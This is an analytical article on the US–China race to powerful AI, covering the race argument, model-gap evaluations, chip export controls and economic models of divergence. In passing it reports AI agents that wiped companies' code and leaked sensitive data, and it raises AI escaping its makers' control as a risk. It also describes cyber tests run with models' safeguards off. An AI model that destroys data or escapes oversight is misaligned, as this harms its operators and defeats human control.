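# Strategic risks of a race to powerful AI between the United States and China

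## The two countries, the technology and the argument about coming first

The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence (AI). Many politicians, company heads and analysts, most of them American, describe the rivalry between the two countries as a race to build powerful AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at most cognitive work. Some of them argue that the first country to build it could outgrow the other, use new kinds of cyberattacks and influence campaigns against it, and keep its advantage permanently. Sceptics doubt that the race has an end point, or that reaching one first would bring lasting power.

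### The technology

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the most common term for human-level AI and also the least settled. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), written by Jacob Stokes for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses the term for AI that can reach human levels of performance on a wide variety of tasks. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it more strictly as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, which arguably includes physical labour.

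In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) sort the competing definitions by milestone. AI might first match humans at AI research, then at non-physical scientific work in general, then at all cognitive work, and last at physical work. They think this order is plausible because progress tends to be fastest where success is easy to check and data are easy to get. A country could therefore be first by one definition and second by another. Automating AI research would affect how fast AI itself improves, while automating physical work would affect factories and armies.

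Superintelligence, in the technical literature, means AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. American officials now use the word more loosely. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" and giving regulators 60 days to define the new term, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The government's broadcaster, VOA, has also adopted the term, and its *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* explains "SI" as what people commonly call AI. So when Trump says his country leads in superintelligence, he means AI in general.

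A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Building one takes enormous amounts of compute, the computing capacity for training and running AI. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026, on more than 100,000 graphics processors at a site in Texas. Chips are physical goods, so governments can try to keep them from a rival. A country with more chips can also run more copies of a finished model. Many of those copies now work as AI agents, which are models that use software tools to take actions over many steps with little human direction.

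In late 2026, the strongest AI systems write most of the code at major AI companies, according to *Policy on the AI Exponential* by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. OpenAI claims in *GPT-6 Astra* that its model of that name scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics. InfoQ (2026) reports that the same model, with its safeguards off, found and used two previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and OpenAI rated its cyber capabilities "critical". A more specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, found 81 unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. These are largely the companies' own results.

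Whether any of this amounts to AGI depends on the definition. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters at Astra's launch that the arrival of AGI "might be about this model".

### Who is racing, and in which contests

Private companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build the American systems. New models come out quickly. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagships from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI within ten days, with one from the Chinese company Alibaba in between.

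The US government supports its AI companies partly by restricting their competitors. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, the Biden administration limited China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration added domestic support for energy, data centres and chip factories, along with less regulation. It also urged American companies to publish open versions of their models so that the world would not depend on Chinese ones.

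Chinese companies in the race include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu, as well as the chipmaker Huawei. Analysts disagree about how far the Chinese state is racing towards AGI. The Special Competitive Studies Project (2025), an American policy group, judged that China trailed in the performance of its best models but was better organised to pursue AGI. Stokes found in August 2026 that AGI was moving up Beijing's list of priorities but was not the guiding aim that it is in Silicon Valley. In public, President Xi Jinping speaks of cooperation. He said in a July 2026 speech that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). He has also offered open-source AI to developing nations, which is both a form of cooperation and a bid for users.

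The word "race" covers more than one contest. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, distinguishes five, drawing on earlier work by Colin Kahl, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd:

- the technological race to develop AGI;
- the race to put AI to military and intelligence use;
- the race to adopt AI throughout the national economy;
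- the international race to supply the AI that other countries run on;
- the management of large-scale AI risk, where the danger is that competitors drag each other's safety standards down.

A country can lead in one of these and trail in another. It could have the world's best model while its rival's factories or foreign customers get more out of a slightly worse one. Participants in a discussion summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) cautioned against treating the competition as a simple or symmetric race.

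Jackson also disputes the idea that the race has a finish line. Even if some threshold of capability exists, he argues, the benefits of crossing it build up over years, as firms and agencies learn to use the technology. He borrows from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who separates the sprint to advanced AI from the marathon of spreading it through an economy. Jackson adds that spreading AI also brings harm. AI agents have already wiped companies' code and leaked sensitive information, and he expects such accidents to become a permanent feature of economies that rely on AI agents. If so, a country that loses the sprint but handles accidents better could come out ahead. His scenarios are hypothetical, and they assume that the winner of the sprint cannot use its head start to decide the contest before the technology has spread far. People who think that coming first is decisive reject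 that assumption.

### The argument in five premises and a conclusion

Those who believe in a decisive race seldom spell out every premise. In full, there are five.

1. One side can reach powerful AI clearly before the other. The lead has to last long enough to be of use, and the leader has to know that it has one. Neither is certain. Stokes points out that AGI might emerge gradually, with no single moment that anyone could observe.

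2. Getting there first brings a large and growing economic advantage. The supply of human labour limits how fast an economy can grow. If machines could do all that workers do at lower cost, Negele and colleagues explain, this limit would disappear, and a country with such machines might outgrow a rival without them. It could also decide which other countries may use its systems, and on what terms. A report from RAND gives the name "decisive economic advantage" to the case where an early lead feeds on itself: capable AI, wide use and reinvestment keep widening the gap. Forecasts of the underlying growth lie very far apart. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add between 1.1 and 1.6 per cent to output over ten years in all, while some others predict growth of well over 10 per cent a year.

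3. Powerful AI gives its owner new means of attack through computers and information. Officials believe that it would greatly strengthen cyberattacks and surveillance, according to TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, perhaps to the point of knocking an adversary's nuclear arsenal offline. Stokes adds the possibility that one country consolidates its influence over what people around the world read and hear.

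4. Self-improving AI widens the gap. Once AI can do the research that produces better AI, each generation helps to build the next, a process that researchers call recursive self-improvement. Suppose that two countries are six months apart when it starts. If progress in the leading country speeds up tenfold, six months of calendar time become five years' worth of progress at the old rate, and the follower sees the distance grow although it has not slowed down at all.

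5. The winner can make the result permanent. It would have to turn its lead into a position that the loser could not reverse later by research, theft, alliance or force.

From these premises they conclude that each side must race.

Many earlier technologies have given countries an economic advantage and better means of attack, and rivals have usually caught up. The claims about self-improvement and permanence make the argument urgent because they imply that a country that fell behind could never catch up. The conclusion also depends on an unlisted premise, that racing is less dangerous than the alternatives. A country might accept all five premises and still prefer a mutual halt, if it thought one was possible, or fear that a hurried project would escape its makers' control.

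Beliefs about these premises seem to change what people recommend. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants advised the US government after the imagined arrival of an AGI. Those who thought AGI conferred a first-mover advantage (an initial benefit of being ahead) wanted a more aggressive response, even though it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. The exercises recorded opinions about a hypothetical event, so they cannot show whether the advantage would be real.

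### Aschenbrenner's version

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave an early and unusually complete statement of the argument in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He starts from the claim that superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers working around the clock, who could fit a century of progress in military technology into less than a decade.

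He illustrates the value of such a lead with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition, which he credits with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 dead and Iraq at least 20,000. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a lead of months might be enough in a very fast intelligence explosion (self-improvement strong enough that progress keeps accelerating). He thinks such a lead would probably overcome even nuclear deterrence, since better sensors could find submarines and robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors.

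The Gulf War analogy is weaker than it looks. Critics cited by Negele and colleagues also attribute the outcome to Iraq's isolation and its forces' poor training, command and morale. The coalition's technological advantage in 1991 came from equipment it had already built in quantity and deployed. Aschenbrenner has to assume that automated research would produce working weapons almost as fast as it produces designs. He concedes that unknown frictions could slow this down, but argues that a decisive advantage would not require godlike capabilities.

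His discussion of permanent power is mainly about dictators' control of their own countries. Every past dictatorship depended on soldiers and police who might refuse orders. A ruler with an obedient robotic police force and near-perfect lie detection would no longer face that risk and could hold power indefinitely. To argue that one country could permanently dominate another, he relies on the military case and on both governments' fear that being months behind could mean being behind for ever.

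He wants the United States and its allies to be about two years ahead so that they can slow down at critical moments, for example to spend six months making sure that a new system is safe. With a lead of only two months, he expects both sides to rush and any victory to be pyrrhic. Once an American win is certain, he would offer China a share in the peaceful benefits and no interference in its affairs, in return for rules against proliferation. He thinks an earlier treaty is fanciful, because either side could gain too much by breaking it in secret.

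More than two years later, Aschenbrenner's forecasts have a mixed record. He correctly predicted early automation of software engineering. He also warned against writing off the Chinese companies, and in January 2025 DeepSeek released a model that performed comparably to some of OpenAI's best, at a far lower cost by its own figures. His record looks weaker on compute, where he thought it quite plausible that China would outbuild the United States. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment* cites an estimate from an Anthropic paper that Huawei will reach only 4 per cent of Nvidia's aggregate computing capacity in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. However, Anthropic campaigns for tight chip controls, and the estimate compares companies rather than countries. Aschenbrenner also tied his forecast to an all-out effort by Beijing, and Stokes sees no clear sign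 of one yet. It is too early to judge his forecast of AGI around 2027, and because people define the term differently, the date may well pass without agreement on whether he was right.

### What officials and companies take from it

American officials have adopted the conclusion more readily than the full reasoning behind it. In the foreword to the Action Plan, Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. David Sacks, then his adviser on AI, said in January 2025 that no American should accept a world in which China reaped AI's economic and military benefits. A month later, Vice President J.D. Vance told an audience in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Representative Brian Mast, who chairs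 the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Senator Jim Banks voiced concern that China was eroding America's lead. That November, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "globalist regulation" of AI in any form. *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) notes his repeated warnings that such rules could hold the country back against China.

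Yet the Action Plan did not mention AGI. Dean Ball, who worked on it in the White House, told TIME in 2025 that most people in the administration thought recursive self-improvement was overblown and an intelligence explosion unlikely. They had in mind something closer to ordinary great-power competition over growth, weapons and markets. Their case for racing did not depend on an intelligence explosion, so evidence against one would hardly have changed their minds.

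Amodei comes nearer to the full argument, cautiously suggesting that a temporary lead might become a durable one. In a January 2026 essay, he wrote that AI "better than humans at essentially everything" could be two years away, and that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*. A critical essay, *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, summarises the dangers he lists, which include cyberattacks of unprecedented effectiveness, manipulation by AI-generated propaganda and a "global totalitarian dictatorship". His company, Anthropic, concludes that democracies must lead in AI and must protect their lead in compute. Tarun Chhabra, who had advised the Biden White House on technology, told the Senate on Anthropic's behalf that access to advanced chips was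 the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap (Chhabra, 2025).

OpenAI drew a different lesson from the same rivalry. After DeepSeek's release, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, told the White House that the American lead was narrowing and asked for less regulation. Both companies have a commercial stake in the measures they propose. Their argument may still be right, but that stake is a reason to check each premise separately rather than accept the conclusion because many powerful people endorse it.

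### From capability to power

Stokes, writing for CNAS, makes the most direct challenge to the race argument from within the American security establishment. Building AGI, he writes, would not "automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". A state would have to apply AGI to particular tasks that bring wealth, power or influence, and AGI would have to do them at a lower cost than other means. Sometimes the conversion might not work at all. He expects AGI to shift the balance between the two countries in five ways. Three resemble the advantages in the race argument: faster growth, influence over information and new military capabilities. The other two are large-scale loss of control and political upheaval, and either could leave the winner weaker than before.

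Stokes offers this as informed speculation about a world in which AGI is imminent or already exists. He does not conclude that coming second would be harmless. He advises Washington to keep American technology out of China's AI programme, and to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI if China builds it first.

His objection makes the dispute about time. If converting powerful AI into factories, weapons and influence takes ten years, and the rival catches up in one, the leader gains little from having been first. Aschenbrenner, however, suggests that the first superintelligent systems might be enough on their own, before anyone deploys them widely, because superhuman hacking could shut down an opponent's armed forces without new factories. The value of coming first therefore depends largely on whether any use of powerful AI can skip this slow conversion, and on how many months or years the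 lead would last.

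## How large the lead is and what closes it

Whether one country can reach powerful AI clearly before the other depends on how far ahead it is, how quickly its rival can copy its advances, and whether the rival is trying to build powerful AI too. Researchers who study Chinese policy disagree about whether Beijing wants AGI.

### Whether China is trying to build AGI

China's most comprehensive national AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative of 2025, aims to spread AI through the economy. It does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer, and its most urgent aims are to boost growth and ease the country's demographic problems. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 commits China only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". By 2030, Beijing wants an AI industry worth $100 billion and more than $1 trillion of added value in other industries, according to RAND's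 *Full Stack* (2025). Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology and are not aiming for AGI (Chan 2026).

Other analysts see a second aim alongside diffusion. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* describes a policy of pursuing both frontier breakthroughs, which would give the state its own artificial general intelligence (AGI), and wide use, which would make the technology profitable. Beijing and several provinces began setting up AGI initiatives in 2020. Analysts at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, agree that China is ahead in applying AI across society but deny that it has played down AGI. China's national plan of 2017, published years before ChatGPT, sought a "first mover advantage". CSET interprets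 this as a lead that would keep widening because AI might generate better versions of itself, which is also the reasoning behind the American fear.

Part of the disagreement may come from translation. The Chinese term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which could mean a human-level mind or just a model with many uses. That would help explain why the Jamestown analyst finds targets linked to AGI in the AI+ plan, while Transformer's writer finds no mention of AGI in the same plan. In his report for CNAS, Stokes considers four interpretations of China's approach and concludes that it is a messy, still-developing mix of all four.

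Chinese companies state the goal more openly. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, but their companies have far less money for it than American ones. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by the spring of 2026, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. The four biggest American cloud companies together announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings (2026). Some prominent Chinese scientists also doubt the American method of training ever larger language models. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, believe that a general intelligence must be able to act in the physical world.

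Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, gives a more practical reason for the difference. She argues that Chinese laboratories have fewer advanced chips and less capital, so they would be unwise to put all their resources into scale. If she is right, we can infer little from China's present restraint about what it would do with more chips.

### The claim that there is no race

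Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, calls the race towards decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". He fears that it will become self-fulfilling, because each government that believes in the race gives the other a reason to join it. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) calls the race narrative powerful but misleading. Critics of the narrative point out how useful it has been. In 2017 Sam Altman, who now heads OpenAI, told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his organisation needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Beijing has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, as a state-led push for AGI on the American model would require. It is building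 a network to pool computing across public and private data centres, but RAND's researchers found that it allocates chips to companies inefficiently.

These critics make a good case that American companies have exaggerated China's intentions, but China could end up with an AGI even if its government never set out to build one. DeepSeek could build it for its own commercial or scientific reasons, with help from a state that only wanted better factories.

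In EIG's December 2024 interview *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy*, Jeffrey Ding called China a fast follower and said the belief that it was about to overtake America was an illusion. He accepts that the countries compete but thinks politicians focus on the wrong contest. His theory is that great powers rise by spreading general-purpose technologies through their economies, and that inventing them first matters less. In an interview with The Wire China, he also argues that the United States is better than China at spreading them, which contradicts the analysts at CSET. The figures are consistent with both views. Microsoft estimated in November 2025 that 26.3 per cent of working-age Americans used AI, against 15.4 per cent of working-age Chinese. The American rate is clearly higher, but CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* calculates that these rates amount to about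 58 million American users and 150 million Chinese ones.

### Eight months or two

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has made the most careful public comparison of the two countries' models. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026).

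CAISI estimates each model's capability θ and each question's difficulty δ together from the results of many models on many questions, giving equal weight to cyber skills, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. In its method, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. When capability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI reports capability on a scale where each additional 200 points multiplies the odds of success by about three.

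DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That difference multiplies the odds of solving a task by roughly 13, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving. CAISI also expresses the gap in time, by finding when American models performed as well as the Chinese model does now. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

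DeepSeek's own results suggest a gap of about two months, since they put the model level with two American models of that age. The choice of tests explains much of the difference:

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | Solve competition mathematics | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Answer hard science questions | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix faults in software | 81% | 74% |
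| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | Work out abstract patterns | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench, unpublished | Rewrite programs in another language | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve difficult hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |

The two models are close on well-known tests and far apart on unpublished ones. Developers can tune a model to a well-known test, or the test's questions can leak into the training data. A test on which every good model scores above 90 per cent also cannot show how far apart the models are. CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results, while DeepSeek chose which results to publish. Eight months is therefore the more credible figure. However, CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which administers the chip controls and so has an interest in whether they appear to work.

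The Cipher Brief's opinion essay *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* puts the gap at two to three months, close to what DeepSeek's figures imply. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that leads on benchmarks change hands monthly and give no lasting advantage. Single scores do move that fast, but in CAISI's combined measure the American frontier has tended to stay about eight months ahead.

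### Hacking skill, open models and computing power

Cyber tests show a wide gap in one of the skills that would matter most in a conflict. In July 2026, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated company network of about 20 computers. Taking over the network requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest models did so in six and seven of ten.

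In another test, the institutes asked models to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. The most serious attacks let the attacker run any code on the victim's machine. The leading models achieved this for 20 of the flaws on average, and Kimi K3 for none.

The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards, which normally restrict such requests, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The weaker Chinese model might therefore be more useful to an ordinary criminal. The simulated network also had no defenders, so the results do not show how well either country's models would perform against an alert opponent. UK AISI separately estimated in July 2026 that two Chinese models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

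Both of those were open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months. This gap is not the same as China's lag behind the United States. The best-known open models are Chinese, but some American models are also open, and some leading Chinese models are closed, including the one behind ByteDance's chatbot Doubao.

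The countries are much further apart in compute. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's performance in GPU clusters, the linked processors that train and run AI, and China had 15 per cent, according to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*. These figures are old for such a fast-growing industry. The low estimates of Huawei's output suggest that China cannot soon close the gap with its own chips. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* calls hardware the clearest American advantage but finds that China has a growing edge in energy, which data centres need in huge amounts.

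### How followers catch up

When a laboratory publishes a method that works, its rivals can adopt it without repeating the experiments that failed. Open weights help rivals even more, because they can run the finished model, study it and train it further. At present, open weights mostly help others catch up with China, since the most innovative American companies keep theirs secret. If American companies published the weights of their best models, as the Trump administration's Action Plan encouraged, Chinese laboratories could use those too.

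Distillation can let a laboratory learn from a rival's model even when the model's weights are secret. The laboratory sends the model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers, at a fraction of the cost of developing the same capabilities independently. American companies forbid competitors to do this. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) summarises research by Daniel Remler and Ben Hayum, who describe Chinese campaigns to gain unauthorised access to American models and extract their capabilities. They present these campaigns as a way around the shortage of chips.

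A follower can't distill the leader's model until it is available to customers. Distillation can therefore keep a follower within a few months of the leader indefinitely without ever putting it ahead. A leader that kept its best model for internal use would prevent followers from distilling it, but would lose the revenue from selling it.

Theft could close the lead faster, because a trained model is a file, and a spy who copied it would get the whole capability at once. The thief would still need chips to run it, and might struggle to build its successor without the people who made it. Staff who change employers take some of their knowledge with them, including which ideas failed and how to keep a large training run from collapsing. Segal notes that China trains close to half of the world's top AI researchers while the United States attracts the most talented ones, so many of the people who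 know how American systems work have studied in China. American immigration policy could therefore affect the lead, since researchers who feel unwelcome may go home.

### The case for restricting chips

Knowledge is hard to contain, so American policy concentrates on hardware. A country with few chips must choose between using them to test ideas, train the final model and run copies of it for users. According to RAND, Chinese companies already have to choose between making quick progress on models and preparing for further sanctions.

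Supporters of controls can point to the persistent eight-month gap, China's small share of the world's compute, and Chinese demand for restricted chips. As the United States tightened its rules, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that Chinese companies could not lawfully buy these chips but apparently could rent time on them in foreign data centres. They would have had less reason to rent if Huawei could have supplied enough chips of similar quality.

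US policy on chip exports has been inconsistent. Early in 2026 the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. Janet Egan and James Sanders of CNAS argued that this threatened a key advantage of American AI over Chinese AI. In their view, the controls had been worth having precisely because they forced Chinese laboratories to train on weaker hardware.

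In November, by contrast, the administration tightened its controls. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule on remote access to chips on the 16th, and it took effect three days later. Suppliers of advanced chips now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use the chips to give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is less than 1% of the number of processors OpenAI used to train GPT-6 Astra, so the rule leaves Chinese customers enough computing power for modest projects but far too little for a frontier model.

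The rule also covers chips already abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that a data centre that starts renting to a Chinese company may need permission for hardware it installed earlier. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), operators who already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence, and a licence is also necessary when someone else uses the chips to train models for Chinese customers. Shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil now need their own licences, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements.

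Enforcement will be difficult. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones, so a Chinese company might be able to rent smaller numbers of chips from many unconnected ones. This would work better for running copies of a finished model than for training a new one. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a shopper or social media user sees next, and an inspector may find it hard to tell whether a rented chip is being used for one.

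Its legal basis is uncertain too. BIS now claims that its rules have barred this kind of renting since 2023. But it had previously advised that providing computing capacity was a service its export regulations did not cover, and had supported a bill to extend its powers, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The announcement said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which the firm takes as a sign of a split inside the government.

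### The case against, and China's reply

David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own. Nvidia calls the export controls misguided and says that America wins by sharing its technology, though it would also profit from the sales. Each restriction guarantees that Huawei gets customers who might otherwise have preferred Nvidia, and their orders pay for better Chinese chips. The shortage of chips also encourages Chinese developers to get more out of the ones they have. DeepSeek V4 was cheaper to run than the closest comparable American model on five of the seven tests where CAISI compared costs.

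The two sides may both be right, over different periods. Controls can hold China back for several years while it builds a chip industry that later makes them useless. Someone who expects AGI by 2028 will accept that trade-off, but someone who expects it in 2045 probably will not. Egan and Michelle Nie of CNAS want to keep controls effective for longer by restricting chipmaking machines, which would limit China's chip production for years. The steady gap between American and Chinese models does not settle whether controls work, because nobody can observe how fast Chinese AI would have advanced without them. The gap might have been smaller with free trade in chips, or distillation might have kept it near eight months anyway.

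China can retaliate by restricting exports of materials. It banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, where manufacturers use them in semiconductors, optics and munitions, then suspended the ban during a trade truce. The suspension was due to expire in late November 2026. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the remote access rule. Beijing could also bring back its controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. Doing so would hurt its own exporters and end a truce that both leaders say they want to keep, which may be why it has preferred to negotiate. Still, if both countries imposed embargoes, data-centre construction could slow in both and leave the lead much as it was.

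### What "first" can mean

One set of tests put DeepSeek V4 two months behind and another put it eight months behind. The uncertainty is almost as large as the lead, which would make it hard to name a winner. These comparisons also cover only released models. A laboratory in either country might have a much better model still in testing, and its rivals would find out late or by spying. A government that believed it was half a year ahead could be wrong about the size of its lead or, in a close race, about which country was ahead.

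It is also unclear what would count as winning, because progress is uneven. The leading Chinese model matched GPT-5.5 in competition mathematics but solved fewer than half as many hacking challenges, so which country reaches AGI first could depend on how AGI is defined. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* argues that a narrow lead could be decisive if progress continues to a superintelligence that improves itself. If AI remains uneven and runs into limits, the essay finds a stronger case for investing in adoption. An eight-month lead in today's models would then mean about eight months of better products, unless self-improvement extended the lead.

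The American lead in compute could last longer than the lead in models. Suppose China matched an American AGI after eight months but had only a fifth of the computing power, roughly the ratio in May 2025. If its models were equally efficient, China could run only a fifth as many copies, so it would have fewer artificial researchers, engineers and hackers at work until it made or bought more chips.

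## How an economic lead could compound instead of fading

A country that can run five times as many artificial workers as its rival will probably produce more, but its lead need not keep growing. In the twentieth century, Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades, partly because they could adopt technology others had already developed. People who expect a decisive race think AI would reverse this pattern, and the leading country would grow faster.

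In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), the White House's Council of Economic Advisers asks whether AI could cause countries' economies to diverge as the Industrial Revolution did. The council collects forecasts in which AI raises GDP by about 1 to 45 per cent, mostly over ten years. It thinks recent investment already seems to rule out the lowest forecasts, since AI-related investment added 1.3 per cent to GDP, at an annualised rate, in the first half of 2025. However, building a data centre adds to GDP even if its AI never makes anyone more productive.

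Even under the highest of these forecasts, China could still catch up. If the United States gained the full 45 per cent and China gained nothing, the US economy would grow by less than half relative to China's. But the forecasts assume that AI replaces only part of human labour. For complete replacement, the council cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which the economy grows by 45 per cent every year, and then excludes AGI as out of scope. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of the president's annual economic report, also excludes AGI, so the official work on divergence omits the technology that the race is supposed to be about.

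### A head start and a decisive advantage

In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), RAND economist Tobias Sytsma models two competing economies after the arrival of AI that can do any work a human can. He distinguishes a temporary first-mover advantage from a decisive economic advantage, in which the lead widens by itself until no policy open to the follower could restore the balance in time to matter.

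Whether an economic lead is decisive or only a first-mover advantage depends on whether it is growing or shrinking, not on its size. A country 5 per cent ahead could have a decisive advantage if its lead is growing, while a country ten times as productive as its rival has only a first-mover advantage if that ratio is shrinking. Sytsma does not claim that a decisive advantage would be permanent or that it would let a country force others to obey it.

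### Three gaps that feed one another

The model follows the leader's advantage in three things: the quality of its AI (x), how widely its economy uses AI (z), and the hardware it has to run AI on (h). Δ stands for the gap between leader and follower, and each equation gives the speed at which one gap grows or shrinks:

- Technology: dΔx/dt = φ + λ_x·Δx + β·min(Δz, Δh)
- Deployment: dΔz/dt = ξ + ρ·Δx + λ_z·Δz − τ·max(Δz − Δh, 0)
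- Hardware: dΔh/dt = ψ + μ·Δy + λ_h·Δh

The first term in each equation (φ, ξ or ψ) is the head start, which widens the gap for between three months and two years and then fades. Each λ is the rate at which a gap grows or shrinks on its own. A negative λ means the follower catches up, by copying technology or building its own data centres. At −0.14 a year, for example, the gap halves in about five years. A positive λ_x would mean the technology gap keeps growing on its own, because better AI helps the leader build still better AI.

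The other terms connect the gaps. Using AI widely teaches the leader how to improve it (β), and better AI is worth using more widely (ρ). A larger income gap (Δy) lets the richer country buy more hardware (μ). The last term in the deployment equation slows the leader when its advantage in using AI exceeds its advantage in hardware, because it lacks the hardware to run the extra AI. The parameter τ sets the strength of this effect.

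Income depends on technology, deployment and ordinary capital such as factories and roads. Suppose the leader's technology is 20 per cent better and its wider use of AI gives it 30 per cent more effective labour. Its output per person will be 56 per cent higher (1.2 × 1.3) once investment has caught up, but only about 37 per cent higher before then, because capital accounts for 30 per cent of production in the model. Slow investment therefore gives the follower more time, but Sytsma shows that it cannot make a widening technology gap close.

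### Two ways to diverge without self-improvement

Even if the follower copies steadily, so that λ_x is negative, the lead can still grow. One way is through what Sytsma calls the development flywheel. It needs plenty of hardware, and it works when

β × ρ > λ_x × λ_z.

Better technology leads to wider use, at strength ρ, while imitation narrows the deployment gap at rate λ_z. Wider use then improves the technology, at strength β, while copying narrows the technology gap at rate λ_x. If ρβ is greater than λ_zλ_x, the lead grows with each cycle.

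The other way starts when hardware runs short. One might expect a shortage of chips to hold the leader back until its rival catches up. But the leader is richer, so it can spend more on hardware, learn more from using it, and become richer again. In the version of the model where investment adjusts quickly, the lead grows if

β × μ > λ_x × (λ_h + μ).

Hardware then acts as a moat, because the follower's lower income stops it from buying its way across.

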